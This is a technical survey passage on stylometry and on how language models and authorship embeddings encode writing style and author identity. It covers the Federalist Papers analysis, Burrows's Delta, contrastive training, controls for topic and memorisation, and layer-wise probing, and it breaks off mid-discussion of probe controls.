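# Where author identity and writing style live inside language model representations

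## How style identifies writers, and how a language model comes to represent it

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to work out who wrote a text. Literary scholars, historians and forensic linguists use it for authorship attribution (deciding who wrote a text, with or without a list of candidates) and authorship verification (deciding whether two texts have the same author). Both tasks rely on the assumption that people have mostly unconscious habits of language that stay fairly stable from one text to the next.

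Although large language models are trained to predict text and were not designed for stylometry, they learn a good deal about how people write. The strongest can often name the writer of a single text. Researchers have begun to look inside the models for what makes this possible, using ideas from classical stylometry and neural network research.

### Counting words in the Federalist Papers

Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published the *Federalist* essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Of the 77 essays that ran in newspapers, historians generally attributed 5 to Jay, 43 to Hamilton, 14 to Madison and 3 to Hamilton and Madison jointly. The other 12 were credited to Hamilton in some lists of authors and to Madison in others.

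Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted words to try to determine whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers. Both men wrote in the same ornate style, and their sentences averaged almost the same length, 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Their vocabulary was more useful, but much of it depends on the subject. Either man would use "war" more often in an essay about the army than in one about voting. Mosteller and Wallace called such words contextual and considered them dangerous. They preferred function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, because a writer uses them at much the same rate on any topic. The best single one was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times in every 1,000 words and Madison about once in 6,000.

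Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many words using Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a person's prior odds by a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is the probability of the observed word count if Hamilton wrote the essay, divided by its probability if Madison did. In their example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times, and a 2,000-word essay contains it four times. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, the probability of that count is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, so the evidence favours Madison by about 10 to 1. A reader who started at even odds should now favour Madison by about 10 to 1, and one who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should come down to about 100 to 1. If the words vary independently, their ratios can be multiplied together, so a few dozen weak clues can make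 a strong case.

Using 30 words in their final analysis, Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison. The weakest result was for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after a correction for known approximations. For other essays the raw odds ran into the millions, which they advised readers not to take at face value. Such odds hold only if the model of word counts is right and nothing outside it went wrong, such as an arithmetic error or one man heavily revising the other's draft. They had reason to worry about the model, because the odds for one known Hamilton essay changed by a factor of 22,000 when they replaced the Poisson with a distribution that lets an author's rate vary from essay to essay.

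### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a much simpler method, Delta, which copes with any number of candidates. The analyst takes a collection of texts, lists its most frequent words, and works out the rate of each word in each text. Each rate then becomes a z-score: the rate minus the word's average across the collection, divided by its standard deviation. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts:

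$$\Delta=\frac{|z_1-z'_1|+|z_2-z'_2|+\dots+|z_n-z'_n|}{n},\qquad z_i=\frac{p_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the z-scores of word $i$ in the first and second text, $n$ is the number of words on the list, $p_i$ is the rate of word $i$ in the text, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate across the collection. The candidate with the smallest Delta to the disputed text is the best guess for the author.

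Here is a small example with invented rates per 1,000 words, for three function words and two candidates. The z-scores stand in brackets.

| Word | Mean (s.d.) in collection | Author A | Author B | Disputed text | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (5) | 65 (1.0) | 55 (−1.0) | 62 (0.4) | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| to | 30 (4) | 32 (0.5) | 30 (0.0) | 31 (0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| upon | 1.0 (0.5) | 2.0 (2.0) | 0.5 (−1.0) | 0.5 (−1.0) | 3.0 | 0.0 |

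The gaps to A add up to 3.85, so Delta is 3.85 / 3 = 1.28. The gaps to B add up to 1.65, so Delta is 0.55, and the method picks B. Using raw rates would have led to A, because the total difference is 5.5 occurrences per 1,000 words from A and 8 from B. "The" is so common that it dominates those totals. Z-scores put "upon" on the same scale as "the".

Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that the collection mean cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another. Each gap is the difference in rates divided by the standard deviation, so a word that most writers use at the same rate counts for more when somebody departs from it. They also break Delta down word by word. In the example, "upon" contributes 3.0 of the 3.85 that separates the disputed text from A. An analyst can then check whether the word reflects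 a habit or a topic, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

A variant called Cosine Delta compares the angle between the two lists of z-scores and ignores their magnitude. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for lists that point opposite ways. The disputed text scores −0.58 with A and 0.38 with B, so B is still the closer match.

In *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) tested these measures on English, French and German collections of 75 novels, three each by 25 authors. Without z-scores, words outside the hundred most frequent hardly affected the result, and the novels were grouped poorly. With z-scores, Cosine Delta put most novels with others by the same author across a wide range of word-list lengths, though nobody had a good theory of why it worked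 so well.

Those were whole novels. At Hamilton's rate, a 200-word passage contains "upon" 0.6 times on average, and under the Poisson model more than half of such passages would not contain it. Delta also cannot answer "none of these", so it would pick B in the example even if a third person had written the text. Pronin and Kazartsev note that most researchers now train classifiers on labelled texts for attribution, and that Delta is used mainly to explore collections. Laramée (2018) provides a tutorial on running Delta.

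### Measuring how well a score separates two classes

Every method in this field produces a score, and studies use different units to report how well that score separates two classes, such as one author's texts and another's. One unit is d′ (read "d-prime"), the difference between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Mosteller and Wallace computed nearly the same measure, though not under that name, in a side analysis that scored each paper by a weighted sum of its word rates. Hamilton and Madison were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the papers used to choose the words and weights, but 4.5 apart on papers held back for testing. The words marked beforehand as possibly highly contextual did worst, with their separation falling from 1.3 to 0.3, while the separation for "upon" alone rose from 3.3 to 3.8. When a study reports only the separation on the texts used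 to build its method, the separation on new texts is probably smaller.

The other common unit is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the two units convert by

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

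where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between two random scores varies more than either score alone. A d′ of 1 gives an AUC of about 0.76.

How useful an authorship score is depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a score ranks the true author above a random wrong candidate 76% of the time. That is a useful clue when there is only one wrong candidate, but if there are 1,000, about 240 of them will on average rank above the true author, and picking the top-ranked candidate by score alone will almost never be correct.

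### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The numbers the model computes for each token at each layer are called activations.

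Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this machinery as a running sum. Each token has one vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). This is an example of a readout, a step by which information in the activations reaches the model's answer. The stream can hold information that no readout uses, so much of the research separates what a model holds from what it uses.

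*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. A 500-token text therefore produces about 65 million numbers.

Any one of those numbers may mean nothing on its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations along which some property increases. To find how far along a direction a token lies, they multiply the vector by the token's activations, number by number, and add up the products (the dot product). If formal texts score high and casual ones low, the direction is a candidate for formality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a linear feature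 in this way.

The weighted sum of word rates that Mosteller and Wallace computed in the Federalist study is also a dot product, and their weights are a direction that runs from Madison to Hamilton. Each of their axes was a word, but a language model's axes have no labels, so researchers have to find out what a direction tracks by checking how different texts score along it.

Two kinds of transformer matter here. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, produce text one token at a time, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Only the last token's vector has access to the whole text, so researchers who study style in these models often have to choose between using that vector and averaging over many. Encoders read the whole text at once and return vectors instead of new text. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues,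 2026) analyzes small encoders, with 149 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and 768 activations per token at each layer. They are trained to give similar vectors to passages by the same author and dissimilar vectors to passages by different authors. Chatbots are not trained this way, so a result about such an encoder may not carry over to a generative model.

### Why predicting the next token rewards inferring the writer

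A generative model starts its training on one task. It sees the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and pays a penalty that grows as the probability of the actual next token shrinks. Hamilton and Madison show why it helps to know who is writing. A predictor that cannot tell them apart, and thinks them equally likely, should expect "upon" about 1.6 times in 1,000 words, the average of their two rates. One that has recognised Hamilton from the earlier sentences should expect it 3 times, and will pay a smaller penalty on Hamilton's prose. In general, the best prediction is a weighted average over possible writers $a$:

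$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_{a} p(a\mid x_{1:t})\;p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},a)$$

The first factor in the sum is the probability that $a$ is the writer, given the text so far. Mosteller and Wallace calculated this probability for the disputed essays. A model that predicts well has to come close to the sum's result, though it need not compute the sum explicitly.

Knowing who the writer is helps a model predict the next token only a little, but over a very large amount of text even a small improvement is worth learning. "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" whoever is writing, and grammar and subject matter determine much of the rest. The blog post *Truesight*, whose title is an informal name for a model's ability to infer facts about a writer that the text does not state, therefore goes too far when it calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next token. *Generalization Bounds for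 Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives each document a hidden context that shifts the word probabilities, much like $a$ in the formula, and says that short-range patterns should be largely the same in every document. The hidden context could be a topic or a genre as well as a person.

Jacob Andreas tested the idea on a toy case in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He invented an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers, each writing only what fitted that type's beliefs, and trained a small network on 10,000 of its articles without labelling the authors. When the network wrote articles, 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and 36% fitted only the third, close to the equal shares in the training data. A simple linear model could also identify the type of author from the network's internal state. So a network can learn to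 represent who is writing just from being trained to predict text. The experiment doesn't show whether this also happens for the style of one person among millions, because it had only three types of author and they differed in what they believed.

Most evidence from real writers is reported as perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text (lower is better). *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019) reports that a model predicts text better when it has information about the author. In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2024), further training a 7-billion-parameter model on one author at a time lowered perplexity on unseen text for every author in the study. The largest drop was 13.6%, or about a fifth of a bit per token, for an 18th-century writer whose English was furthest from the modern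 text the model had been trained on. Some of that drop must reflect the English of the period rather than the writer's own style. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with each author's earlier writing as context then did better on several other tasks.

Analysts can also train one language model per candidate and attribute a disputed text to the candidate whose model gives it the lowest perplexity, meaning the model predicts it best. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, recounts how a network of this kind, with a separate output for each author, won the English and Greek parts of a 2015 verification contest but did badly on the Dutch part. Its designer blamed a large difference in genre between the known and the questioned texts. An unfamiliar genre raises perplexity too, and this can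 easily outweigh the effect of a familiar author's style.

Training therefore rewards any grouping of writers that improves prediction. For an author with thousands of pages in the training data, the useful group may contain only that author. For someone who left three forum posts, a description like "software engineer, not a native speaker, annoyed" probably provides most of the possible improvement.

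### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When researchers write that a model "represents style" or "recognises an author", they may mean any of these:

- The model represents measurable style features, such as sentence length, punctuation or the rate of "upon". Every text has these, whoever wrote it.
- It represents a style specific to one person, a combination of habits that recurs across that person's texts and sets them apart from other people's.
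- It can supply that person's name.
- It can tell whether a human or a language model wrote the text.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. The last, detecting AI text, is an example. Collections such as the blogger Gwern's *'stylometry' directory* list AI-text detectors alongside studies of who is behind the novelist Elena Ferrante, and the methods overlap. But a detector can work by recognizing one habit that chatbots share, and such a detector can't tell human writers apart. Word counts that separate Hamilton from Madison perfectly would also not help identify a chatbot's essay, since no chatbot was among the candidates.

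Recognising a style is also different from naming its author. A program can establish that two anonymous posts share an author without identifying who wrote them. In the Federalist study, the counts showed only that the disputed essays resembled one group of known essays more than the other. Historians had already attributed that group to Madison. A model can also name an author correctly without recognising the style, because it has memorised the passage or because the text mentions an employer or a town. *Truesight* therefore proposes separate tests for authors whose writing a model may have seen in training and for authors it cannot have seen.

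Style features and personal style are the hardest pair to keep apart, since the one consists of the other. Kulumba and colleagues compared encoders that shared the same starting network and training data and differed in how they scored the similarity of two passages. Word length, punctuation density and function-word frequency were about equally easy to read from the activations of every encoder, including an off-the-shelf one that had no training in authorship. Yet when the task was to find other passages by the same authors, the best encoder placed 50% of them in its top twenty results and the worst of those trained for the task 12%. Readable features were present in all of them and did not account for the difference. (The "authors" here were teams of scientists who had published together, so even this is a step away from one person's style.)

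Similarly, generative models can switch between formal and casual prose on request, but according to *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a few samples are often not enough for them to pick up a particular author's style. Part of the difficulty is that an author's samples combine their style with their usual topics. A model that sees five abstracts by a chemist may pick up the subject matter but not the chemist's style, and a careless experimenter can also mistake topic for style.

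## Choosing texts that separate style from topic

Mosteller and Wallace tried to avoid words that depend on the subject, but a neural network can use any difference between two authors' texts. If every essay by Hamilton were about banks and every essay by Madison about elections, the network could tell them apart by topic without learning anything about their style. The first step in a study of style is therefore to assemble texts in which only style identifies the author. Nobody fully manages this, because people choose their words partly to suit their subject, but there are reasonable controls for the main cues other than style.

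### Topic and genre

Topic alone can identify people. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with 34 new computational linguistics papers. Given five keywords for each paper and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. It did so 53% of the time when given the title and abstract, and 76% of the time when given the full text and asked who wrote it. Because a full paper also has far more topical detail than its abstract, the gap between 53% and 76% is not a measure of style.

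To separate style from topic, researchers usually compare one text, the anchor, with a positive (a text by the same author on a different topic) and a negative (a text by somebody else on the same topic). A method that relies on topic will then pick the wrong text. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) built pairs this way from *Guardian* articles and asked chatbots whether both texts had the same author. In a test where a quarter of the pairs did, GPT-4-turbo was correct for about 46% of the pairs it called same-author, and the chatbot Kimi for about 17%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4-turbo did much better on the benchmark's other datasets, which did not control for topic. These models are long out of date, but the comparison is worth repeating with current ones.

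Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2024), in *HALvest-Contrastive*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They started from 778,000 papers in HAL, a French open-access repository, and cut the English ones into passages of a few sentences. The anchor and the positive come from different papers by the same authors. The negative comes from a paper in the same field that shares no authors with the anchor.

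To check whether this worked, they ran BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores two texts by the words they share. On four-sentence passages, BM25 scored the positive above the negative 79% of the time when both same-author passages could come from one paper, and 68% when they had to come from different papers. That is still well above the 50% that guessing would give, though the abstract calls the drop a collapse, and with eight-sentence passages BM25 rose back to 78%. The design weakens topic as a clue but doesn't remove it, because researchers return to the same subjects, while two papers in one field may have little in common when the corpus has only 13 fields. A neural network trained on these triplets reached 88% on the four-sentence passages, so it picked up something that shared words don't capture.

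In this corpus, two passages count as having the same author only if their papers list exactly the same people. Single authors account for 51% of the triplets. For the rest, nobody knows which team member wrote the passage, and a model may learn conventions that the whole team shares. Kulumba and colleagues, who studied where encoders compute authorship, tested models on a small set of triplets from the corpus before using them in a patching experiment. Their two best models chose wrongly 2% of the time when the negative came from an entirely different team, but 34% and 36% of the time when the two teams had a member in common. The shared member may have written both passages, or the teams may work on the same topic.

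Genre needs similar care, because the same person writes differently in an email and in an essay. The simplest control is to take every text from one genre, then run a second test in which the positive comes from a different one. The small set of triplets included 48 in which the positive came from a different academic field than the anchor, while the negative came from the anchor's own field. The two best models got only 4% of these wrong, which is good evidence that they were not just matching fields, though all the texts were academic papers.

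Texts with different topic labels can still cover similar topics. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) points out that test sets described as cross-topic often contain topics close to those in the training data. This inflates scores and makes the ranking of methods unstable.

Another approach is to mask the topic words. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes two ways to do this. TextDistortion replaces rare or topical words with symbols. POSNoise replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with the names of their parts of speech, and keeps function words and punctuation. The paper used POSNoise only with non-neural methods, because neural networks depend on what they have learned about whole words. This is also a problem for studying activations, since a language model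 may represent a masked passage as a strange kind of text rather than a sample of someone's prose.

### Length, names, formatting and memorised text

If one author's samples are longer than another's, a classifier can tell them apart by length. Longer texts are also easier to attribute. In the experiments by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 stories over 4,000. Matching lengths controls for this. Kulumba and colleagues aimed for 130 tokens per passage and let the positive and negative passages differ by at most five tokens. However, *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), a study of what happens to authorship signals when AI rewrites a message, kept messages at their natural length because truncation lowers accuracy and leaves fragments that an AI assistant then partly completes. Cutting only at the ends of sentences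 avoids the worst of these problems.

Names and self-citations are more obvious clues. Of 1,559 published peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those and for 17% of the others. AI-generated text accounts for part of that gap. A detector labelled about half of all the reviews as AI-generated, and models could name almost nobody from AI text. Google's Gemini 4 Argon named 12.5% of reviewers who did not cite themselves, but 24.6% once the researchers excluded the reviews labelled as AI-generated. A study of human style should therefore exclude AI text and mask names, organisations, places and links. Masking will still miss many clues, such as the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher", which helped Fable 5.2 identify one reviewer.

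Formatting is harder to deal with because some of it is style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained a network to recognise authors on Reddit and then sorted its vectors into seven clusters. In one cluster, 90% of the comments used a curly apostrophe, against an average of 0% in the others. In another, 72% contained line breaks, against 22%. A curly apostrophe may reflect somebody's phone more than how they write. But the network also grouped together comments with no final full stop, and many people would call leaving it out a habit of style. It is sensible to standardise apostrophes, spacing and line breaks, and to report results both with and without the original punctuation and capitals.

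The last confound is memorised text. Desai and colleagues used two kinds of text to rule it out. The first was a set of 15,136 anonymous reviews, never made public, for a 2020 machine learning conference. One of the researchers had helped run the conference, and ran these experiments alone so that nobody else saw the reviews. The second was public writing from after 22 September 2026, when Opus 5.5 came out. They used the release date rather than the model's stated knowledge cutoff because a stated cutoff generally covers only the first stage of training.

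Using private or new text rules out recall of the passage, but the model's training data may still include the author's other writing. That is acceptable when testing whether a model can identify an anonymous author. A study of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar author's style from a page or two needs writers who have published little or nothing.

### Paraphrase, and the TruesightBench proposal

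Paraphrase reverses the controls above by changing the style and keeping the content, so any accuracy that survives probably came from content. *The Assistant Erased You* compared attribution before and after heavy AI rewriting. The stronger of its two attribution methods lost 66.5 percentage points on blogs, whose authors write about many topics, and 52.5 on emails from the company Enron. It had no significant loss on news stories, because each reporter covers a beat and the topic identifies the reporter.

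Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style. On private peer reviews, the two models they tested became less accurate at identifying authors, falling from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, so it had probably been relying mostly on content. These figures are rough because a rewrite can leave traces of style, such as the order of an author's points.

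The blog post *Truesight* combines most of these controls in a proposed benchmark called TruesightBench. It has no results, as the author wrote that none of the work had been done. To test models on authors they cannot have seen, recruited writers would each produce several short texts on set prompts, so the topics would also be known. A model would guess traits such as the writer's native language or profession, and pick the writer from a list of candidates. It would then repeat the task on altered copies of each text, with names masked, punctuation and capitals standardised, sentences shuffled, or the whole text paraphrased. Other tests would compare the same writer's emails, essays and forum posts.

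Chatbots may decline to speculate about people, so the plan is to make the model choose from fixed options or to read off the probability it gives each one. The baselines are random guessing, the most common answer, a classical stylometric classifier and human readers. The classifier is especially useful because a language model that can't beat function-word counts has shown little skill at the task.

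If accuracy holds up on copies with masked names and standardised formatting, the model must be using something less obvious than those clues, as the proposal suggests. The proposal draws the same conclusion from paraphrased copies, but paraphrasing removes the style, so good accuracy on them is a sign that the model was relying on content.

### Contrastive training

Triplets are useful for training as well as testing. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to give similar vectors to passages by the same author. A scoring rule such as cosine similarity compares the vectors, and a common way to train the encoder is to minimise a quantity called the InfoNCE loss:

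$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}+\sum_{n}e^{s(a,n)/\tau}}$$

Here $s(a,p)$ is the score between the anchor and the positive, $s(a,n)$ is the score between the anchor and a negative, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, so the loss is small when the positive scores well above every negative.

Here is an example with invented scores and a temperature of 0.5, the value that Kulumba and colleagues used.

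| Passage compared with the anchor | Score | $e^{\text{score}/0.5}$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: same author, different topic | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.47 |
| Negative: different author, same topic | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.39 |
| Negative: different author, different topic | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.14 |

The loss is −ln 0.47, or about 0.75. Lowering the same-topic negative's score by 0.4 would reduce the loss to 0.51, while lowering the other negative's score by the same amount would reduce it only to 0.67. Training pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its share, so here it pushes 2.7 times as hard on the same-topic negative. The encoder can't separate that passage from the anchor by topic, so it has to find some other difference.

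In practice there are many more negatives, because every other passage in the training batch can serve as one. Kulumba and colleagues used 256 per anchor, and got slightly better results with 512. Occasionally a negative is by the anchor's author, but earlier work on images suggests a few such mistakes do little harm.

The choice of positives matters just as much. If they share a topic with the anchor, the encoder can lower the loss by matching topic words.

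### Four embeddings and what they hold constant

Researchers call the vectors from such encoders authorship embeddings and use them to find texts by the same person and to score imitations. The four encoders below differ mainly in what their training controls for.

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, which turns up to 16 short texts by one author into one 512-number vector. During training, it reads a 32-token excerpt from each text, and its loss closely resembles InfoNCE. Training holds only the author constant, so LUAR can use topic as well as style. The main safeguard against this is testing on new authors and, where dates are available, later texts.

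The largest version was trained on a million Reddit users. On new Reddit users, it placed the right author in its top eight 66% of the time. It also did well on Amazon reviews (69%, among 35,000 authors) and fairly well on fan fiction (42%, among about 16,000). The versions trained on Amazon reviews and fan fiction transferred poorly to Reddit, scoring 24% and 12%. Rivera Soto and colleagues concluded that such models are not universal, and attributed Reddit's advantage to its size and range of topics. In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) retrained LUAR and found the same pattern. On Reddit, the version trained on Reddit scored 70% and the one trained on fan fiction scored 15%.

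Wegmann and colleagues tried to hold topic constant by taking each negative from the same Reddit conversation as the anchor. They also trained networks with negatives from the same subreddit and with random negatives. On new authors, the network trained on random negatives had an AUC of 0.79 when the test negatives were also random, but only 0.58 when they came from the same conversation as the anchor. Most of its advantage over guessing had come from topic, or from something else that people in a conversation share. The network trained on same-conversation negatives scored 0.71 on the random test and 0.69 on the same-conversation test.

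This control has gaps. About a quarter of the same-author pairs also came from a single conversation, so the positives often shared the anchor's topic. And if one message in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", they almost certainly have different authors, whatever their style.

In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) held content constant much more tightly by having GPT-4 write the examples. For each of 40 style features, it produced 100 pairs of near-paraphrases, one with the feature and one with less of it or none. In a triplet built from these pairs, the anchor might be a sentence about a handbag in the active voice, the positive an active sentence about tropical diseases, and the negative the handbag sentence in the passive. Human readers agreed with the labels 92% of the time. The main version of StyleDistance was trained on an equal mix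 of these triplets and the Reddit ones from Wegmann and colleagues.

A test called STEL-or-Content, also from Wegmann and colleagues, sets style directly against content. The embedding has to match an anchor sentence with another in the same style on a different subject, and not with a paraphrase of the anchor in a different style. Guessing would score 0.5. Patel and colleagues report these results:

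| Embedding | Formality | Contractions | Average of five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, with no training in style | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| LUAR | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

All four usually pick the paraphrase, except on formality. The test is harsh because a paraphrase shares so many words with the anchor, but it does show how strongly content affects embeddings that are supposed to ignore it. Wegmann and colleagues report a higher average of 0.42 for their own method, mostly because formality makes up nearly half of their test items.

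Style features that were missing from the training data are harder still. A version of StyleDistance trained only on the GPT-4 examples averaged 0.31. Its average fell to 0.22 when the tested features were left out of its training data, and to 0.18 when related features were left out too. StyleDistance had an average AUC of 0.64 across four public test sets for deciding whether two documents had the same author, against 0.56 for the embedding from Wegmann and colleagues. An AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5. Strict control of content may hurt performance on this task, because features like the active voice are common to millions of writers and do little to identify any one of them.

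*IDIOLEX* (Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) trains separate models for Spanish and Arabic. Each model learns from a ranking in which two sentences from the same Reddit comment should be closest, followed by two by the same author, two from the same dialect community, and two from different communities. A second stage of training adds dialect features from linguistics textbooks, and GPT-5 mini labels each feature as present or absent in each sentence. The ranking does not hold topic constant, and its top level rewards similar topics because sentences in one comment are usually about the same thing.

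Even so, the result seems to depend little on meaning. IDIOLEX's similarity scores correlate only weakly with those of an embedding built to capture meaning (0.09 in Spanish and 0.19 in Arabic). Among Arabic sentences with the same meaning, it scores those from nearby places as more alike. This is strong evidence about dialect but little evidence about individuals. On a Spanish test of attributing single sentences, with a kind of text absent from the training data, IDIOLEX was right 31% of the time, or 38% with further training and added word counts. The best comparison method, an ordinary language encoder trained on the same task, was right 28% of the time. Kantharuban and colleagues do not claim to have separated style from meaning completely.

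*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) argues that a single encoder will always tend to mix style and content, and trains a separate encoder for each. Whichever embedding a study uses, running BM25 or a general-purpose meaning embedding on the same texts first provides a useful baseline. On an English fan fiction test, Kulumba and colleagues found that a meaning embedding with no training in authorship picked the right passage 63% of the time. Their best authorship model scored 74%, and one that averaged each passage into a single vector scored 52%. Without the 63% baseline, the 74% would make the effect of style look much larger than it is.

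## Reading style from each layer with probes

To look for style in a language model's activations, researchers run the model on suitable texts and usually train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts one property of a text from the activations. If a probe accurately predicts from the activations at layer 10 whether an unseen text is formal, that layer carries information about formality, or about something that accompanies formality in those texts. Most of the care in a probing study goes into ruling out the second possibility. Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

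### Turning each text into one vector

The researcher feeds each text to the model and saves the residual stream at every layer. Each layer gives one vector per token, but the probe needs one vector for the whole text, so the researcher either takes the last token's vector or averages the vectors for all tokens.

The last token's vector holds information about earlier tokens only if the attention layers have carried it there. Before the first layer, it holds only the identity of the last token, so a probe could learn only whether the text ends in a full stop, a bracket or some other token. The model also predicts the next token from this vector, so much of its content may concern that prediction.

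Averaging the token vectors gives every token equal weight. Before the first layer, the average is little more than a compressed word count, because each "upon" adds the same vector. In later layers, each token's vector also depends on its context, so the average can reflect word order. But averaging dilutes rare habits, since one semicolon in a 500-token text supplies only one five-hundredth of the average.

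Probe results also depend on the words around the text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied whether language models can tell human-written German from AI-generated German. The prompt asked about authorship after each text, and the main probes used the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Activations there partly reflect the question, so a researcher should give the model the text alone to find out what it picks up without being asked.

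### Fitting the probe and holding texts out

The next step is to fit a separate probe at each layer. For a yes-or-no property the usual choice is logistic regression:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the text's vector, $p$ is the predicted probability that the text has the property, and fitting sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. For a quantity such as average word length, a linear regression predicts the value directly as $w\cdot h+b$. Its usual score is R², the share of the variation between texts that the predictions account for.

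If a study has 300 texts and 4,096 activations per text, some direction will separate almost any labelling of those texts perfectly, even a random one. Researchers therefore regularise the probe, which means adding a penalty for large weights:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \text{prediction loss}+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A small $\lambda$ lets the probe memorise its training texts, while a large one can hide a weak but real signal. Laubrock standardised each activation, for the same reason that Delta uses z-scores, and then chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training texts.

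A probe can memorise its training texts, so researchers should judge it only by its score on held-out texts. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the texts into ten parts, trains the probe on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been tested. Laubrock kept each human text in the same part as the AI texts based on it, so that a probe could not score well by recognising a topic from the training texts.

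A formality probe is best tested on authors who are absent from its training data. Otherwise, it may be predicting formality from who wrote the passage. A probe for one particular author needs that author's texts for training, so the researcher should hold out whole works or topics instead. Splitting passages at random is the weakest option because one page of a chapter can end up in the training set and another in the test set.

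Choosing the layer with the best test score can also inflate a result. The best of 32 scores will be partly luck, because one layer would probably come out ahead by chance even if all were equally informative. One solution is to fix the depth, as Laubrock did by comparing models two thirds of the way through the network. Another is to choose the layer on one set of texts and report its score on another.

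### Shuffled labels, control tasks and word counts

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and run everything again. When Laubrock did this, the average AUC was 0.50, as expected by chance. A higher AUC would have meant that information was leaking from the training texts to the test texts.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more demanding check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

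$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

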